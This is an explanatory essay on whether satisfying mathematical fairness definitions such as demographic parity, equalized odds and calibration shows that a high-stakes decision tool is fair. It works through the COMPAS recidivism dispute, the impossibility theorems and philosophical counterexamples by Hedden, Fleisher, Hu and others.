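# Whether satisfying a mathematical fairness definition is a meaningful success in high-stakes decisions

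## What does it mean for a decision system to satisfy a fairness definition?

Courts, lenders, employers and welfare agencies use statistical scores to help them make decisions about people. A score estimates how likely someone is to have a particular outcome, such as defaulting on a loan or being arrested again within two years. Since the early 2010s, computer scientists have proposed dozens of mathematical conditions for calling a score fair. Most require some statistic of the system's outputs, such as the share of people it wrongly flags, to be equal across groups. Such a condition is called a fairness definition, or fairness criterion, and the measured gap between groups is a fairness metric. A system satisfies the definition when the gap is zero or, because groups in real data almost never match exactly, small enough for the evaluator to ignore.

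These definitions became famous through the case of COMPAS, a tool that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The vendor, then called Northpointe and now equivant, rejected the charge. Its *Response to ProPublica* maintained that the company's risk scales "are equally accurate for blacks and whites".

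A county official must decide whether judges should see these scores. If the vendor's statistics are correct, what the official learns from them depends on which statistic the vendor compared and on what happens to the other statistics when that one is equal.

### From a score to a decision

COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10 and labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". To turn these scores into detention decisions, someone has to choose a threshold, so that the court detains people who score at or above it and releases the rest.

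*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives the risk threshold for detaining a defendant from costs and benefits. Let r be the probability that the defendant will commit a crime if released, b the value of preventing that crime, and c the cost of detention. Detention is then worth rb − c on average and release is worth zero, so detention is at least as good as release when r is at least c/b. If preventing the crime is worth twice the cost of detention, the threshold is 50%. If it is worth ten times that cost, the threshold is 10%.

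So the threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is judged to be, and people's judgements vary a great deal. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that missing a future reoffender is anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. If only errors matter, these ratios imply thresholds of about 28% and 6%. Two courts that weigh the errors differently could use the same score and make very different mistakes.

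In practice, COMPAS informs a judge, who need not apply a fixed cut-off. Evaluators usually pick one anyway, because most fairness definitions apply to a yes-or-no prediction. They then compare each prediction with what later happened. A true positive (TP) is a person whom the tool flagged and who had the outcome. A false positive (FP) is a person who was flagged but did not have the outcome. A false negative (FN) is a person who was not flagged but had the outcome, and a true negative (TN) is a person who was not flagged and did not have it.

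Imagine a tool that scores 1,000 people in each of two groups. The base rate, meaning the share of a group that has the outcome, is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. The tool's results look like this:

| | Group A, flagged | Group A, not flagged | Group B, flagged | Group B, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the outcome | 300 (TP) | 200 (FN) | 180 (TP) | 120 (FN) |
| Does not have it | 200 (FP) | 300 (TN) | 120 (FP) | 580 (TN) |

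From these eight numbers an evaluator can compute all the usual statistics:

| Statistic | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 50% | 30% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 40% | 17% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome rate among the unflagged | FN / (FN + TN) | 40% | 17% |

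This tool treats the two groups equally in two rows and unequally in three. Competing definitions of fairness roughly correspond to different views about which rows matter.

### Three families of definitions

Demographic parity concerns the first row. It requires the tool to flag (or select) each group at the same rate:

P(flagged | group A) = P(flagged | group B)

The moral idea is that the groups have an equal claim to receive, or be spared, whatever the decision maker is handing out, so unequal rates are a problem in themselves. This idea is most persuasive in hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for proportionate selection. Chouldechova found the definition hard to justify for predicting reoffending and set it aside. The tool in the example fails it because the rates are 50% for one group and 30% for the other.

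Demographic parity takes no account of who actually has the outcome. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, thought this a serious flaw, since a firm could satisfy the definition by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. They proposed a definition that they called equalized odds, and which also goes by the name of separation. It requires equal rates of flagging among people who have the outcome, and again among people who don't:

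P(flagged | has the outcome, group A) = P(flagged | has the outcome, group B)

P(flagged | does not have it, group A) = P(flagged | does not have it, group B)

In other words, the true positive rate and the false positive rate must both match across groups. (Equal true positive rates also mean equal false negative rates, since the two add up to one within each group.) The tool in the example meets only the first condition. It correctly flags 60% of the relevant people in each group, but it wrongly flags 40% of the rest in group A and 17% in group B.

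The natural moral objection to unequal errors across groups, which Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) give in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, is that people in one group who will not reoffend have done nothing to warrant higher scores than their counterparts in another. Hardt and colleagues add that equalized odds gives firms an incentive to predict well for the minority. A firm cannot rely on a model that works well only for the majority, because it bears the cost of predicting badly for the minority, and it can reduce that cost by collecting better data. They also describe a weaker version, equal opportunity, which protects only people who would have turned out well. In lending, it requires that applicants who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. Where being flagged is a burden, as in bail, the same reasoning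 calls for equal false positive rates.

The third family, sufficiency, turns the conditional around. It starts from people with the same score and requires them to have the outcome at the same rate:

P(has the outcome | score s, group A) = P(has the outcome | score s, group B), for every score s

The idea here is that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. If it does not, a judge who faces two defendants with the same score has an incentive to treat them differently because of their group, as Kleinberg and colleagues observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* sets out the philosopher Brian Hedden's stronger view that scores with different evidential import for two groups amount to treating individuals differently because of their group membership. Hedden also holds that, of the statistical criteria, only a version of sufficiency is necessary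 for fairness.

Two versions of sufficiency are common. Calibration by group adds the requirement that the outcome rate equal the score itself. In an example from Raghavan (2024), *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, defendants with a predicted risk of 15% must have an outcome rate of 15% in each racial group, not 17% for white defendants and 13% for Black defendants. Predictive parity applies only to people above the threshold and requires the PPV to match across groups.

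A score can be calibrated within each group without satisfying predictive parity. Suppose a calibrated score takes just two values above the threshold, 60% and 90%. If the flagged members of one group split evenly between them, that group's PPV is 75%. If nine in ten of the other group's flagged members have the lower value, its PPV is 63%. Being flagged then implies a higher risk in the first group, even though each score implies the same risk in both. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that calibration by group is a property of the score alone, independent of any later decision. A vendor can therefore check it before any court has chosen a threshold, but can't check predictive parity or error rates until then.

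Predictive parity also covers only one of the tool's two labels. The example tool satisfies it because 60% of the people flagged "high risk" in each group go on to have the outcome. Among the people labeled "low risk", however, 40% of group A and 17% of group B go on to have it. An official who is told only the PPV would not learn that "low risk" means something different in each group.

The old principle of justice that like cases should be treated alike doesn't settle the choice between separation and sufficiency. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, both families of definitions can appeal to it. Separation fits the reading that people who will behave alike should receive like scores, and sufficiency fits the reading that people with like scores should turn out to behave alike.

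Another proposal is to exclude race from a tool's inputs. COMPAS does not use race, yet the dispute still arose. Hardt and colleagues explain that this remedy is weak because other features often carry enough information to predict a person's group, so a model can reproduce the pattern without being given the label. Excluding race is also a condition on a tool's inputs, while the three families concern its outputs.

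### Testing a tool and building one

An auditor can check a finished tool against any of these definitions without knowing how it works, using only each person's prediction, outcome and group. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" for this reason. They note that often no other analysis is possible, because the vendor has published neither the formula nor the training data.

A developer can also use a definition as a constraint. One way is to write it into the training process, so that the software searches for the most accurate model whose gap between groups stays under some limit. Another is to adjust the outputs of a model that has already been trained. Hardt and colleagues show how to do this for equalized odds. When the model gives only a yes or a no, the developer chooses four probabilities, one for each combination of original prediction and group, that a case will receive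 a final flag. These probabilities determine each group's two error rates. Finding the probabilities that make the error rates match across groups with the lowest expected loss is a small linear programming problem.

In the example, the developer could match group B's error rates to group A's by randomly cancelling about 21% of group B's flags and randomly flagging about 32% of its unflagged members. A developer who has the underlying scores can usually do better by setting a different threshold for each group. Either way, the system has to use each person's group when it makes the decision.

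A passing result means something different in each of these two uses. If a developer imposed equal error rates, finding them equal confirms that the procedure worked. Calibration, however, often occurs without anyone aiming for it. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that a score equal to the true risk trivially satisfies their calibration condition. A vendor who reports calibration by group may therefore have done nothing about fairness beyond building a reasonably accurate model. Such a model is worth having, but the official should know whether the vendor aimed for calibration or only measured it.

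### The COMPAS dispute

For its 2016 investigation, ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes what came next. The reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, and any score above "low" as a flag. For the 7,214 people with a full two years of records, they then drew up four-cell tables by race:

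| | Black, flagged | Black, not flagged | White, flagged | White, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 1,369 | 532 | 505 | 461 |
| No new arrest | 805 | 990 | 349 | 1,139 |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones. Among those with a new arrest, it had failed to flag 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white ones. Both differences put Black defendants at a disadvantage, and both violate separation, which requires equal error rates across groups.

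Northpointe answered that ProPublica had chosen the wrong statistics because they did not account for the two groups' different base rates. It proposed predictive parity, a form of sufficiency, instead. In ProPublica's own table, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants were arrested again, so the flag was about equally accurate for both groups and, if anything, slightly more often right for Black defendants. Three criminologists, Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp, also appealed to sufficiency, defending COMPAS as well calibrated.

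The two sides counted the same wrongly flagged defendants but divided by different totals. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants and 349 white ones. ProPublica divided these numbers by all defendants in each group who had no new arrest, which gives 45% and 23%. Northpointe's preferred measure divides them by all flagged defendants in each group, which gives 37% and 41%. Northpointe called this measure "Target Population Error", according to ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*. Only ProPublica's measure is a false positive rate. The two are easy to confuse, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry uses the term "false positive rate" for Northpointe's measure.

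Some of the other objections to ProPublica's analysis turned out to be weak. The racial gap grew when the reporters counted only "high" scores as flags, although critics had said that the original cut-off was too low and inflated the false positive rate. With the higher cut-off, Black defendants with no new arrest were three times as likely to be flagged as their white counterparts. Criminal history did not fully explain the difference either. Using the same data, Chouldechova found that among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. They were still 1.72 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

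*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) correctly points out that a mistake in how the reporters assembled their data inflated the overall recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects predictive values, so the figures of 63% and 59% are probably too high. But it barely changes false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

That leaves a disagreement over which comparison to make. ProPublica's reply to the company cited a source who thought the score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but could be biased from a defendant's. A judge knows the score but not whether the defendant will reoffend, and so wants to know how often people with that score do. A defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know how often the tool flags people who don't. Both questions are reasonable. Could a better tool have made both rates equal across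 groups?

### The impossibility results

In general it could not. The reason is a piece of arithmetic, which Chouldechova published in the wake of the dispute.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. Then pN of them have the outcome, and the tool correctly flags TPR × pN of those. These true positives make up a share PPV of everyone with a flag, so for each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiply the two to get the number of false positives, and divide by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome. The result is:

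FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Chouldechova writes 1 − FNR in place of TPR, where FNR is the false negative rate, but the equation is the same. It holds for any tool and any group. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, the second and third factors are equal, so the false positive rates can match only if p/(1 − p) also matches. The developer has no control over that factor, so retraining cannot equalize the false positive rates while the PPV and TPR remain unchanged. In the example, the false positive rate for group A is 1 × 0.67 × 0.6, which is 200/500 or 40%. For group B, it is 0.43 × 0.67 × 0.6, which is 120/700 or 17%.

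The developer therefore has to choose which measure will differ between the groups. One option is to keep the PPV at 60% in both groups and lower group A's false positive rate to 17%. Group A's true positive rate then falls from 60% to 26%, so the tool misses nearly three quarters of the people in group A it is meant to identify. Another is to equalise both error rates at group A's levels and accept unequal PPVs, so that a flagged person has a 60% risk in group A and a 39% risk in group B. The third is to accept unequal false positive rates, as the tool already does. Chouldechova did the first calculation for COMPAS and found that matching the white false positive rate while keeping the PPV equal would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. She preferred, at least in some cases, to give up equal PPVs.

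The equation explains less of ProPublica's finding than people sometimes suppose. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that the bias arises inevitably from the test's design. Strictly, predictive parity makes some gap in error rates inevitable, but it doesn't determine the size of that gap. The base rates in the data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal PPVs and equal true positive rates, these base rates would make the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one. The observed ratio was 1.9 because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders (72% against 52%), and the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants offset only part of that. A different threshold or model would have produced a different gap.

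Kleinberg and colleagues proved a companion result for scores without a threshold. They consider three conditions: calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups for people who do not have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who do. The last two are versions of separation for a score that can take many values.

In a calibrated group, the scores, written as probabilities, add up to the number of people who have the outcome. Let p be the group's base rate, x the average score of people who have the outcome, and y the average score of people who do not. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − x). If two groups have different base rates, x and y can be the same in both only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means that everyone who will have the outcome gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0.

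All three conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can nearly satisfy all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. COMPAS was close to neither. Besides the gap in base rates, Northpointe's own analysis put the accuracy of COMPAS at roughly 0.7 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfection. This means that if you pick one person who reoffended and one who did not, the first has the higher score about 70% of the time.

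Raghavan, who proved the theorem with two colleagues, resists reading it as an argument against algorithms. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so a judge who estimates risk by intuition faces the same conflict, except that nobody has written the judge's estimates down.

Raghavan describes work by Reich and Vijaykumar in which a score is calibrated in each group and the decisions based on it have equal error rates across groups. This does not contradict the theorem, because calibration holds for the score and equal error rates hold for the decisions. But it requires the human decision maker to apply a simple threshold to the score, which judges may decline to do.

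Otherwise one has to choose, and the choice should depend partly on what a flag does to people. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing rule that gives flagged defendants the maximum term and everyone else the minimum. Among people who will not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups then equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two terms. With ProPublica's figures and terms that differ by a year, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months longer on average than their white counterparts. But some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help. The federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment, for example, supports efforts to reduce reoffending, and a high score there may be closer to a benefit. The same gap in false positive rates would then mean that Black defendants who would not have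 reoffended were more likely than white ones to receive help they did not need.

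## Does meeting or failing a definition prove anything about fairness?

The COMPAS tool roughly satisfied one definition of fairness and failed another. What this implies about the tool depends on how the definitions relate to fairness itself. Satisfying a definition may be necessary for fairness, meaning that every fair system satisfies it, or sufficient, meaning that every system that satisfies it is fair. Or the result may only be evidence that changes how likely the system is to be fair.

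Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, observes that the two main uses of fairness definitions depend on different assumptions. ProPublica found that COMPAS had unequal false positive rates and concluded that it was biased, which follows only if equal rates are necessary for fairness. A developer who trains a model to meet a definition, and regards it as fair for that reason, assumes that meeting the definition is sufficient. So does a vendor who answers a charge of bias by reporting that its tool meets a definition. Anyone who takes the word "definition" literally has to accept both assumptions.

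The definitions conflict, so they can't all be necessary for fairness unless fairness is impossible whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. But the conflict doesn't show which ones aren't necessary. To find out, philosophers have mostly looked for counterexamples. A definition isn't necessary if a fair system can fail it, and it isn't sufficient if an unfair system can satisfy it.

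### Fair systems that fail

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) gives the best-known counterexample. Each person is randomly assigned a biased coin and a room, A or B. Each coin is labeled with its true probability of landing heads. To predict who will toss heads, an algorithm uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

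Suppose the coins in each room land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate (people who toss heads) | 10/20 | 10/20 |
| Share predicted to toss heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 | 6/10 |

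The algorithm violates demographic parity, separation and predictive parity. This happens because most coins in room A have a chance of heads far from 0.5, which makes them easy to predict, while all the coins in room B are close to 0.5. The algorithm therefore makes eight mistakes in room B and only four in room A. The impossibility results don't explain these violations, because the base rates are equal. The algorithm still satisfies calibration by group, because a coin labelled 0.6 lands heads 60% of the time in either room.

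If Hedden is right, a tool can be fair without meeting either side's criterion in the COMPAS dispute, whether ProPublica's equal error rates or Northpointe's predictive parity. Only the score-by-score version of sufficiency could still be a requirement for fairness.

Hedden concedes that rooms are very unlike races. Nobody has been oppressed for being in room B, and being there has no effect on anyone's coin. But one clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim of necessity. The case can't explain a gap in a real tool, however. Two rooms of 20 people can easily differ by luck, but random assignment would almost never produce such different rooms if each held thousands. ProPublica's table covered thousands of defendants, so luck is not a plausible explanation of its gap in false positive rates. Something about the defendants' lives, the records or the tool produced that gap, and the official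 would want to know what it was.

In *People are not coins* (2023), Eleonora Viganò, Corinna Hertweck, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi raise a different objection. They accept that Hedden has shown that some predictive systems can be fair without satisfying the definitions, but deny that he has shown this for systems that judge one person by data about others. We can learn a coin's bias by tossing that coin a thousand times, but we can't learn a defendant's risk that way, so a machine learning system has to infer it from what other people did. Nearly all the systems whose fairness is disputed work this way.

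Fleisher replies with a modified story in which a factory makes the coins in runs, and every coin in a run has the same bias. The labels now come from past tosses of other coins in the run, and society uses the predictions to hand out a scarce good that it has decided to allocate by lottery. The algorithm now relies on data about others and is used to decide something important, yet it still seems fair, and the error rates still differ.

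I think this answers the objection as Hertweck and colleagues state it, though not everything behind it.

Unlike coins from one run, two defendants with the same age and record may not be alike, and either can reasonably object to a system that treats them as if they were.

Fleisher gives a counterexample without coins, borrowed from the philosopher Clinton Castro. A court offers free anger management counselling to defendants whom a tool flags as at high risk of violence. Men commit more violent offences than women, so a well-calibrated but imperfect tool will wrongly flag a larger share of harmless men than of harmless women. Few people would call this unfair to anyone.

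### Is calibration the exception?

Hedden thinks that calibration by group may be a genuine requirement of fairness, because a score should mean the same thing whatever a person's group. But calibration can require using group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but we know that every coin in room A has a bias of 0.1 and every coin in room B a bias of 0.3. The only way to calibrate the scores is to base them on room membership. If fairness can't require both calibration and blindness to group membership, Hedden would give up blindness.

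In Fleisher's counterexample, a city decides which houses need lead paint removed. The work is cheap and missing a house may mean a poisoned child, so the city's system gives every house the maximum score of 10. If 40% of Black-owned houses and 20% of white-owned houses contain lead, a Black-owned house is twice as likely to contain lead as a white-owned house with the same score. This violates calibration by group, but nobody has a reasonable complaint, because every house gets treated.

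A defender of calibration could reasonably reply that Hedden's claim is about predictions, which he distinguishes from the decisions people base on them. A score of 10 for every house looks more like a decision to treat them all than a prediction. The city could have estimated each house's risk with a calibrated score, ignored the estimates, and sent out the same work crews.

Lippert-Rasmussen's *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* describes a case that is harder to dismiss. In it, 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Because past discrimination kept women from gaining experience, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women are. A hiring committee correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified applicants of each sex. It approves 194 men, 162 of them qualified, and 66 women, 18 of them qualified. Its verdicts are badly miscalibrated, since 84%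 of the men it approves are qualified but only 27% of the women are.

Yet a standard test for hiring discrimination, sending out identical applications under male and female names, would find no bias. Moving towards calibration would mean favouring men over equally qualified women. A strict calibration requirement would allow men to complain of bias in a process that already gave them extra points for being men, which Lippert-Rasmussen finds implausible. He is less certain about sentencing, but argues that anyone who wants a different standard there should explain why.

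The philosopher Lily Hu attacks Hedden's argument for calibration directly in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024). Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them and not for others. Hu imagines an algorithm that gives a score of 8 to people in eight groups of equal size, whose members have the outcome at these rates:

| People with a score of 8 | Men | Women |
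|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Among people with a score of 8, the average risk is 80% for both Black and white people and for each age, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. It is not calibrated by sex, since the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8, has a risk of 80% if we classify her by race or by age, 67.5% if we classify her by sex, and 70% if we use all three.

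Philosophers of probability call this difficulty the reference class problem. If we say that Emily's 8 means the same as a Black defendant's 8 because the tool is calibrated by race, we assume that race is the right way to classify them both. Hedden gives no argument for that assumption, and it is probably false. Checking more groups helps, but only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every group, because the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong are themselves a group. Hu adds that if we knew the right class for each person, we could look up the risk directly and would not need calibration to interpret the score.

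Hu allows that calibration may still be useful as a diagnostic. An official who learns that a score of 8 means 80% for one race and 60% for another has learned something important about the tool. But the official can't promise that a calibrated score means the same thing for any two defendants who receive it.

Separation, which requires equal error rates across groups, has the same weakness. In *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, Castro and Loi reject the idea that equal error rates give individuals equal chances. Many tools are deterministic, so a defendant's own chance of being wrongly flagged is either zero or one, whatever the rate for the group. Even a tool that uses chance can have equal error rates for men and women, and for Black and white people, but higher error rates for Black women.

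Benjamin Eva has proposed replacing calibration with a condition called base rate tracking. As Eva states it in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (2024), the difference between two groups' average scores should equal the difference between their base rates. The thought is that a difference in treatment needs a matching difference in the people treated. His argument against calibration, which Hu reproduces, concerns drivers whom an insurer scores by credit rating alone:

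| Drivers (groups of equal size) | Actual risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

Young drivers with a score of 5% have a higher risk than old drivers with the same score, while young drivers with a score of 10% have a lower risk, so the scores are not calibrated by age. But both age groups have an average risk of 3.75% and an average score of 7.5%. The scores therefore satisfy base rate tracking, and Eva judges that the insurer favours neither group.

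Hu doubts this. An old driver with good credit gets the same score as a riskier young driver, and it hardly helps that driver that old drivers with bad credit are charged too little for their risk. The insurer also divides young drivers by credit, although credit predicts nothing about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry questions the other half of Eva's condition, which forbids treating groups as equally risky when they are not. Airports screen everyone's bags although passengers pose different risks, and most people regard that as fair. Fleisher's lead case is another example, since every house gets the same score despite the different base rates.

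Eva's condition, base rate tracking, also conflicts with another fairness definition. Any score that is calibrated in the strict sense, where the numbers equal the actual risks, satisfies base rate tracking, because each group's average score then equals its base rate. Base rate tracking is the weaker condition, since a score can satisfy it without being calibrated. But Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that even base rate tracking can't be combined with equalized odds outside trivial cases. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, show that a different weakening of calibration, called Spanning, is compatible with equalized odds. This removes one objection to treating both Spanning and equalized odds as necessary for fairness, but it doesn't show that either is necessary.

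### Unfair systems that pass

The claim that meeting a definition is enough for fairness is easier to refute. Fleisher describes Eva's example of redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages in Black neighbourhoods as a way of refusing Black applicants. A bank scores applicants by postcode alone. Suppose that 10% of borrowers default in the north of a city and 30% in the south, and that Black and white borrowers in the same area default at the same rate. Of 1,000 white applicants, 800 live in the north, while 800 of 1,000 Black applicants live in the south.

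The bank's scores are perfectly calibrated by race, because a score of 30% means a 30% default rate for Black and white applicants alike. They also satisfy base rate tracking. But if the bank lends only in the north, it turns away 76% of the Black applicants who would have repaid and 16% of the white ones. It could have told many of these people apart by their incomes or credit histories, and it chose a crude score to keep Black applicants out. Hedden can accept that this is unfair, since he claims only that calibration may be necessary for fairness and suggests that fairness may also forbid using proxies for race.

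The redlining bank would have failed separation, but separation has counterexamples too. The philosopher Robert Long describes developers who equalise false positive rates by making a score less accurate for the group they mean to protect, as do Corbett-Davies and Goel. Members of that group then face more errors than necessary. In Fleisher's variant, the developer of COMPAS raises the scores of white defendants. On ProPublica's figures, matching the Black false positive rate would mean wrongly flagging about 318 more white defendants. The tool would still wrongly flag the same 805 Black defendants, so the change would harm those white defendants without helping anyone.

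In a third kind of case, a tool works for only one group. Suppose a college uses a classifier to predict which applicants will graduate. 800 applicants are white and 200 are Black, and half of each group would graduate. The classifier picks 400 white applicants very accurately and 100 Black applicants at random. It satisfies demographic parity because it picks half of each group, but about 50 Black applicants who would have graduated are rejected by chance.

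Fleisher extends this case to separation by supposing that the lottery happens to pick the right Black students. This is less convincing, because Hedden states the definitions in terms of expected rates so that luck can't satisfy them, and a lottery is expected to pick good and bad candidates at the same rate. If the college drew few enough names, the lottery could match the white group's false positive rate, but it would then miss most of the good Black candidates, so its true positive rate would be too low. The case therefore refutes demographic parity, and equal false positive rates taken alone, but not separation, which also requires equal true positive rates.

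### A result as evidence

Fleisher proposes that auditors can still use fairness definitions as evidence, even if the definitions are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Failing a definition can be evidence that a system is unfair, and satisfying it can be evidence that the system is fair. Similarly, a suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt, although they are neither necessary nor sufficient for it, since murderers wear gloves and innocent people have their belongings stolen.

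Whether a result is evidence depends on what the evaluator already knows. In Fleisher's procedure, the evaluator starts with the moral principles that apply to the decision and the relevant social and causal facts, such as who is harmed by each error and whether base rates differ. The evaluator uses these to work out what results a fair system would produce, then compares them with the actual results. A mismatch may mean that the system is unfair, but it may also mean that the evaluator has misunderstood the situation, which is one reason to investigate before judging.

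Fleisher's example is a credit score that consumers use to judge whether they can afford a loan. Its only purpose is to inform them, so a fair version should be equally informative for Black and white users. We should therefore expect it to be calibrated by group, and failing that test would be evidence of unfairness. If the groups repay at different rates, a calibrated but imperfect score will normally have unequal false positive rates, so finding them would not be evidence of unfairness.

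Further information can undercut evidence by removing its connection to the conclusion. An admissions score that is miscalibrated by race looks suspicious until we learn that the college designed it to make up for past exclusion (Fleisher assumes that such policies can be fair). Further information can also rebut evidence by supporting the opposite conclusion more strongly. Lisa's coat on the rack suggests that she is in the office, but a trustworthy colleague's word that she is out outweighs it. Fleisher thinks COMPAS is a case of rebuttal, in which the failure on false positive rates outweighs the pass on calibration.

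If we treat results as evidence, we can also see what goes wrong in levelling down, which changes the evidence about a problem without necessarily changing the problem. A developer who raises white defendants' scores until the false positive rates match improves the test result but leaves in place whatever made the original result worrying. Fleisher calls this "news management", a term he takes from the philosopher David Lewis.

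Metrics may sometimes be useful as constraints as well as diagnostics, and Fleisher does not rule this out. If bad training data have made a score misleading for one group, and the main harm comes from the tool's own mistakes, forcing the score to be calibrated may fix the underlying fault. Before imposing a constraint, a developer should find out what caused the gap and whether the constraint would remove that cause.

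### Conditions that vary with the context

The main rival to Fleisher's view is contextualism, the idea that each definition is a necessary condition for fairness, but only in certain contexts. For example, separation might be required for bail decisions and calibration for consumer credit. The conflict between definitions then matters less, because they need not apply to the same decision.

Fleisher discusses a version by Michele Loi, Anders Herlitz and Hoda Heidari. Their principle is that equally deserving people should have equal chances of a benefit whatever their group, where "deserving" covers need, effort or anything else that justifies different treatment. They apply it to a school that gives cash to pupils who would otherwise drop out. Need justifies the payment, so pupils with the same need should have the same chance of receiving it, which is what separation requires.

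Fleisher complains that contextualists multiply kinds of fairness merely to rescue a set of statistical formulas. This has little force against Loi and colleagues, who start from a single moral principle, as Fleisher acknowledges. His more serious complaint is that counterexamples reappear inside each context. Suppose the same school wants to redress past wrongs and deliberately gives more of the cash to Black pupils. More Black pupils who would have stayed anyway now receive money, so separation fails, yet Fleisher considers the scheme fair.

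Contextualists can answer that past injustice itself justifies different treatment, so the school has changed who deserves the money. Fleisher finds this ad hoc, but the principle was always meant to allow justifications other than need. He also suggests that a school could break the rule by giving cash to every pupil, but this would satisfy separation perfectly, because the false positive rate would be 100% in both groups and the false negative rate would be zero in both.

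The two views therefore seem closer than Fleisher suggests. Both require an evaluator to settle the moral question before choosing a statistic. But when a system fails the chosen test, a contextualist who chose correctly can declare the system unfair, while on Fleisher's view there may still be an innocent explanation. Fleisher's caution seems right, because the counterexamples often depend on a detail that the statistics do not contain, such as a college's reason for adjusting its scores.

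He also considers the view that failing a definition always makes a system somewhat less fair, even if other considerations outweigh that unfairness. He replies that an innocent process and a discriminatory one can produce the same numbers, and that the process, rather than the numbers, explains any wrong. Hedden's coin example supports this reply, because if the algorithm in the two rooms is perfectly fair, its unequal error rates do not make it even slightly unfair.

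### How strong is the evidence?

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman treats her preferred metric, the ratio of false positives to false negatives, as evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, a court should weigh the harm of detaining a harmless person against the harm of releasing a dangerous one in the same way for every race. Different ratios across races suggest that it may not be doing so. In ProPublica's table, COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants and about 0.8 among white defendants.

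Hellman argues that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives only suggests unfairness, because the ratio also depends on base rates. Suppose a test is wrong about 20% of the people who have a trait and 20% of those who don't. In a group of 1,000 where 50% have the trait, it produces 100 false positives and 100 false negatives. In a group of the same size where 20% have it, it produces 160 and 40. The ratio rises from 1 to 4, although the test works equally well in both groups.

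"Suggests" can mean anything from a faint hint to near proof, and Fleisher is not much more precise. He says that the evidence can be weak or very strong, depending partly on how probable the result would be if the hypothesis were true. An evaluator also needs to know how probable the result would be for a fair system, because a result is evidence of unfairness to the extent that it is more probable for an unfair system than for a fair one.

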